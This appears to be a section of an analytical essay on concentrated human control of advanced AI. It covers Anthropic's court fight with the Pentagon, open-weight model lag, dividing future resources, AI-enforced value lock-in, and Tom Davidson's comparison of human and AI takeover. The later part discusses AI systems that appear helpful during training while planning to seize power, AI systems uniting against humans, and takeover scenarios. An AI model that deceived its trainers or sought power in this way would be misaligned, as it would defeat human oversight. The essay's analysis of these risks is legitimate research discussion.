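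Anthropic challenged the action in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August a judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which left in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in their Pentagon work.

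Human refusal has mattered in the past for both of the disputed uses, since soldiers can decline to shoot and officials can decline to spy. Anthropic tried to build a similar refusal into its terms of use, and the government penalized the company for it. That is some reason to doubt that developers can resist a determined state. But the government did not take control of Claude. It restricted its own use of the model and had to defend itself before judges who disagreed.

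The dispute also shows a difficulty with one of the proposed safeguards, buying from several suppliers. This makes a government less vulnerable to a hidden loyalty in any one of them, but it also lets the government replace a supplier that objects to what it is doing.

The best evidence against exclusive access comes from open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with closed models on a common index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.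 Mozilla favours open models, but its figure is close to the four months it quotes from the research group Epoch AI.

A lead of a few months gives a developer only a weak monopoly. But these comparisons use closed models that the public can already pay to use, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which are the ones that raise the worry about exclusive access. Having a model's weights also doesn't give someone the computers needed to run a million copies of it.

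A lag of a few months matters more when AI progresses faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If that length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long. Open-weight models are therefore a good check on exclusive access at the present pace, but they would be a much weaker one if AI began to speed up its own development.

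## Whether rule by a few people would be an existential catastrophe

### By whose values

In the usual argument about misaligned AI, the result is a future that Grace compares to an empty universe. Human non-alignment can't lead to that result, because at least one person gets the future they wanted. The argument from human non-alignment therefore relies on a lower standard for catastrophe, that the future is bad by the values of most other people.

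Two of the three futures in the example would count as existential catastrophes because humans die out. The utilitarian replaces people with pleasure machines, and the deep ecologist may restore a nature with no people in it. The Christian's future is harder to classify. This ruler could keep everyone alive, healthy and well fed, so that few people suffer, and spend all other resources on churches forever.

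That future could still qualify as a permanent loss of control, since almost nobody would have any say in it. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, but in their scenario there may be no human in charge, while in this one there is. The church future qualifies if "humanity" means most humans. It doesn't if "humanity" means the species, because a single emperor would then be enough to keep humanity in control, but that can't be what most people worried about disempowerment have in mind.

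Rule by a few people could also qualify as an existential catastrophe by drastically reducing the value of the future, but people would disagree about how much value was lost. Someone who mainly wants a long, comfortable life among family and friends would lose very little, while someone who hoped that flourishing people would fill the galaxy would lose nearly everything. If most people are more like the first, a future that wastes almost all of humanity's potential might not be catastrophic by most people's values.

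The standard also has to refer to people who were alive before the change. Otherwise a ruler could escape it by raising a large population that loves churches.

### Sharing the future

A commenter on Grace and Young's list objected that many people don't want their ideal imposed everywhere and would be satisfied with a small region of the universe. The utilitarian, the deep ecologist and the Christian could then each take a region.

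How good a region is depends on how value grows with resources. The table compares someone for whom value is proportional to resources with someone for whom it grows as the square root of resources, so that each additional galaxy adds less value.

| Share of all resources | Value if proportional | Value if it grows as the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
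| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both people value an even chance of getting everything or nothing at 50% of the maximum. The first is therefore indifferent between that gamble and a guaranteed half. The second much prefers the guaranteed half, and would take any guaranteed share above a quarter over the gamble.

In the square-root case, someone with probability *p* of winning everything will settle for any share above *p*². Two evenly matched rivals each need just over 25%, so about half of everything is left for them to divide. If the favourite has a 90% chance of winning, they need 81% and the underdog needs 1%, which leaves 18%. At 99%, about 2% is left, and at 100%, nothing is. The stronger side therefore gains less from a deal as power becomes more unequal, and someone with complete control does not need to bargain.

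When value is proportional to resources, the shares that rivals require to accept a division always add up to 100%. A simple division therefore benefits them only by avoiding the losses from a fight.

Trade can do better than a simple division if people want different things. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group are utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, and both get nearly the best future they can imagine. The same resources can also serve more than one group's goals. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

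Similar values don't always make trade easier. Two groups who both care about worship but serve different gods have no obvious compromise, while either could probably make a good deal with an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could help by finding trades that people would miss and by making contracts that nobody can break. It could also make threats more effective. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

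This depends on how many people have goals that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts that scarcity will ever end, because under many value systems more resources are always better. He quotes Christiano's view that growing wealth removes the conflict only "to the extent that people just want to live happy, normal lives". Selfish goals can be unlimited too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people collecting galaxies as others collect coins, or wanting ever more shrines to themselves. They also warn that the timing of a bargain matters, because people who are poor by future standards may settle for a comfortable life, but may want further resources without limit once they have it.

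A ruler who has no need to bargain may still be generous. If the value a ruler places on resources grows with their square root, giving away 1% of everything would lose the ruler only about 0.5% of the maximum value. That 1% of the accessible universe would be far more than enough to give everyone on Earth a comfortable life, so even slight goodwill might prevent what most people would consider a catastrophe. This is the best reason to doubt the AI Impacts conclusion, and it applies even to a ruler whose own ideal is bizarre.

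This argument fails if the ruler objects to how other people live, and not just to the resources they use. A believer may think that unbelief anywhere is an offence to God, and a negative utilitarian may refuse to leave any region where people can suffer. Neither would accept leaving others even a small share of the world. The commenter who raised this objection also thought that the people who control powerful AI may well be those who want to steer most of the world. Another commenter suggested that everyone content with a part could unite against anyone who wants the whole, which would work only while they were together stronger than that person.

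Matthew Barnett has a different reason to doubt the example. He expects that people with aligned AI would mostly use it for their own consumption and spend little on moral ideals. In 2019 the median American household spent about 3.1% of its budget on gifts and charity, despite being many times richer than its ancestors. People also buy AI systems to work for them, so companies have little reason to sell systems that work for the good of the world.

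If Barnett is right, a utilitarian with unlimited power would probably use it for personal luxuries, such as a very large house. That would make conflict between different visions of utopia less likely, but it wouldn't ensure a good future. Barnett compares future AI systems to farm animals, which most people eat even though they dislike animal suffering. If AI systems that can suffer turned out to be more productive, people might create enormous numbers of them. A standard that counts only the values of most humans could miss such a disaster, since most humans might be content with it.

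One reader replied to Barnett that people's selfish desires will be easy to satisfy once they are much richer, so most resources will go toward moral goals. Current spending is weak evidence against this because nobody has yet been rich enough to test it. But billionaires come closest, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth earns in a year.

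### The balance of power

Carlsmith thinks people should be wary of asking how much they would like the universe that somebody else would create as an all-powerful dictator. This test sets an extremely high standard, and existing societies don't rely on anyone meeting it. Shared norms help people live together, but so do laws, incentives and limits on power. In Carlsmith's words, this arrangement involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as dictators. On this view, both AI alignment and alignment between humans are at least partly problems about the balance of power. The first premise of the AI Impacts argument may always have been true without a catastrophe resulting.

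Carlsmith doesn't find this very comforting, because AI might destroy the existing balance. Having many powerful agents instead of one wouldn't be enough either. If one AI wants to maximise staples and another thumbtacks, they may make peace and leave nothing for humans, who are too weak to demand a place in the deal. Goodness needs enough power behind it to protect it, though Carlsmith stresses that it need not rule. Similarly, a treaty among five human rulers could be as bad for everyone else as rule by one.

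In a reply printed beneath the essay, one critic accepts that people will probably fare badly if every powerful agent is indifferent to them, but disputes the stronger claim that each new powerful agent with different values makes things worse for those already there. By that reasoning, population growth would be bad for everyone. An increase from 800 million people to 8 billion reduces each person's share of power by 90%, yet the critic doubts that even a selfish person would be better off in the smaller world.

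The reply extends the point to AI. Humans might live alongside 72 billion AI systems of roughly human ability, or 8 billion that were each nine times as powerful as a person. In both cases, the 8 billion humans would hold a tenth of all power. The author doubts that this would be worse for them, provided the AI systems were not warlike, were part of human culture and did not unite against humans.

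The comparison with population growth is a good objection to anyone who thinks that different values are dangerous in themselves, but it is much weaker against the argument from human non-alignment. Ten people who each have a tenth of the power must cooperate, and each newcomer usually brings something the others want, whereas one person with 99.8% of the power doesn't have to cooperate. Population growth adds people with other values but also spreads power more thinly, so it is evidence about the first premise without the inequality that makes that premise matter.

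### What would make it permanent

A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand. Permanent rule requires a yearly risk of falling very close to zero. No dictatorship has come near this, because rulers die, successors want different things, officials reinterpret their orders, subjects rebel and neighbours invade.

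Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the mental work humans can, could remove these causes of change. They think AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values, and to build institutions of AI systems to competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

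The values could be stored as an AI system that understands them and can judge new situations. Unlike a founder, such a system can be copied exactly, and if the systems that run the government begin to drift, the institution can use the stored copies to correct them. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others, and the institution compares all the copies annually and restores the version that most of them share. With three copies, the chance that a majority is corrupt in a given year is about 0.03%. With eleven, it is about 4 in 10 billion, which gives the original an expected lifetime of more than two billion years.

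The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that errors are independent. Copies might share a flaw, or someone with access to all of them might change them together. But the calculation shows why digital institutions could avoid the slow drift that changes human ones. Loyal AI systems could also replace the people who might rebel. The regime would still face outside threats, so it would need to dominate the world or at least be able to defend itself against everyone else.

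Riedel's definition of lock-in, quoted in *What is lock-in*, includes both requirements. Values are locked in when AGI forms a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, and that decision-maker's values don't change.

The evidence for all this is theoretical. Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called lock-in one of the weakest points of that argument and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later gave a much fuller argument in their 2022 paper, but it addresses whether lock-in would be feasible, not whether a ruler would choose it. A ruler who suspected that their values were mistaken would have reason to leave room for change.

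MacAskill makes a weaker claim in the later *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he argues that people this century will be able to predictably influence the expected value of the far future, which could be true even if no regime lasted for ever. *Here Are The Pathways*, a later LessWrong post, is more specific. It lists "successful alignment to bad values" among the ways an AI-enabled coup could lead to lasting totalitarian rule, but notes that there is little empirical work on such coups.

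### Human and AI takeover compared

Permanent control by a few people might still be better than control by misaligned AI. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, tentatively disagrees in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he posted as rough notes in January 2025 and later revised for Forethought.

Davidson first compares how humans and AI systems are trained. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans when these traits were advantageous, and people sometimes still benefit from them. Developers try to reward AI systems for good behaviour, and can monitor their actions and even their reasoning far more closely than society can monitor a person. Davidson wrote in the rough notes that AI systems are only ever rewarded for "being nice and helpful", but changed this in the revision to "appearing nice and helpful" during one phase of training. The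 change matters because a system that planned to seize power would also have good reason to appear nice.

The comparison should also be between the humans and AI systems that would actually take over, rather than average ones. Davidson is more uncertain about the values of future AI systems than about human values. This means AI systems could have better values on average, while those that seize power have worse values than the humans who would. Suppose the quality of human values follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while for AI systems the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If only agents below −2 seize power, their average is about −2.4 for humans and −2.9 for AI systems.

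Davidson then argues that the cut-off probably doesn't work like this, because whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on how good its long-term goals are. If the two were unrelated, the AI systems that took over would have the same average as all the others, which is 1 in the example. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a developer that failed to teach an AI to respect limits may well have failed to teach it good goals too.

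Davidson also fears human rulers because people willing to seize the world are likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and because humans can be vengeful or sadistic in a way that an AI with strange goals would not be. Rulers whose power was secure would have less to gain from cruelty, however. He also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI able to take over would be less likely than a human ruler to make enormous mistakes, although the human could avoid many of them by following an AI's advice.

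Several commenters thought Davidson's picture of AI was too favourable. They argued that future systems will learn much more from automated tasks that reward success, such as writing software, and less from people who reward kindness. Davidson agrees, and grants that such systems might waste much of the future. One critic added that AI systems trained by reward often learn goals quite different from the intended ones, and that humans might not recognise those goals. Another cited an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for humans. But the model had no money at stake, and its behaviour in a simple game is weak evidence of how a far more capable system that could take over the world would behave.

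The critics' best argument is that a human ruler is less likely than an AI to cause extinction. Very few people want humanity to die out, and most of what people want beyond physical comfort, including love, status and even being feared, involves other people. An AI may have no use for humans. A defender of Davidson's view replied that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed them, and that a dictator might prefer the company of AI systems that were funnier and more attractive. Such a dictator is possible but would be unusual, whereas an AI could cause extinction through indifference. One of the critics also observed that people living under a terrible human regime can still hope for a better one, while extinction is final. They would have much less reason for hope if the regime were locked in.

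Davidson still leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. One reader of the same arguments expects human takeover to be better, with significant uncertainty. The critics seem to have the stronger case on survival, and Davidson on cruelty. His worries about narcissists and sadists apply mainly to people who seize power. They give much less reason to fear an elected government, or a utilitarian who gained immense power legally and had never wanted to rule anyone.
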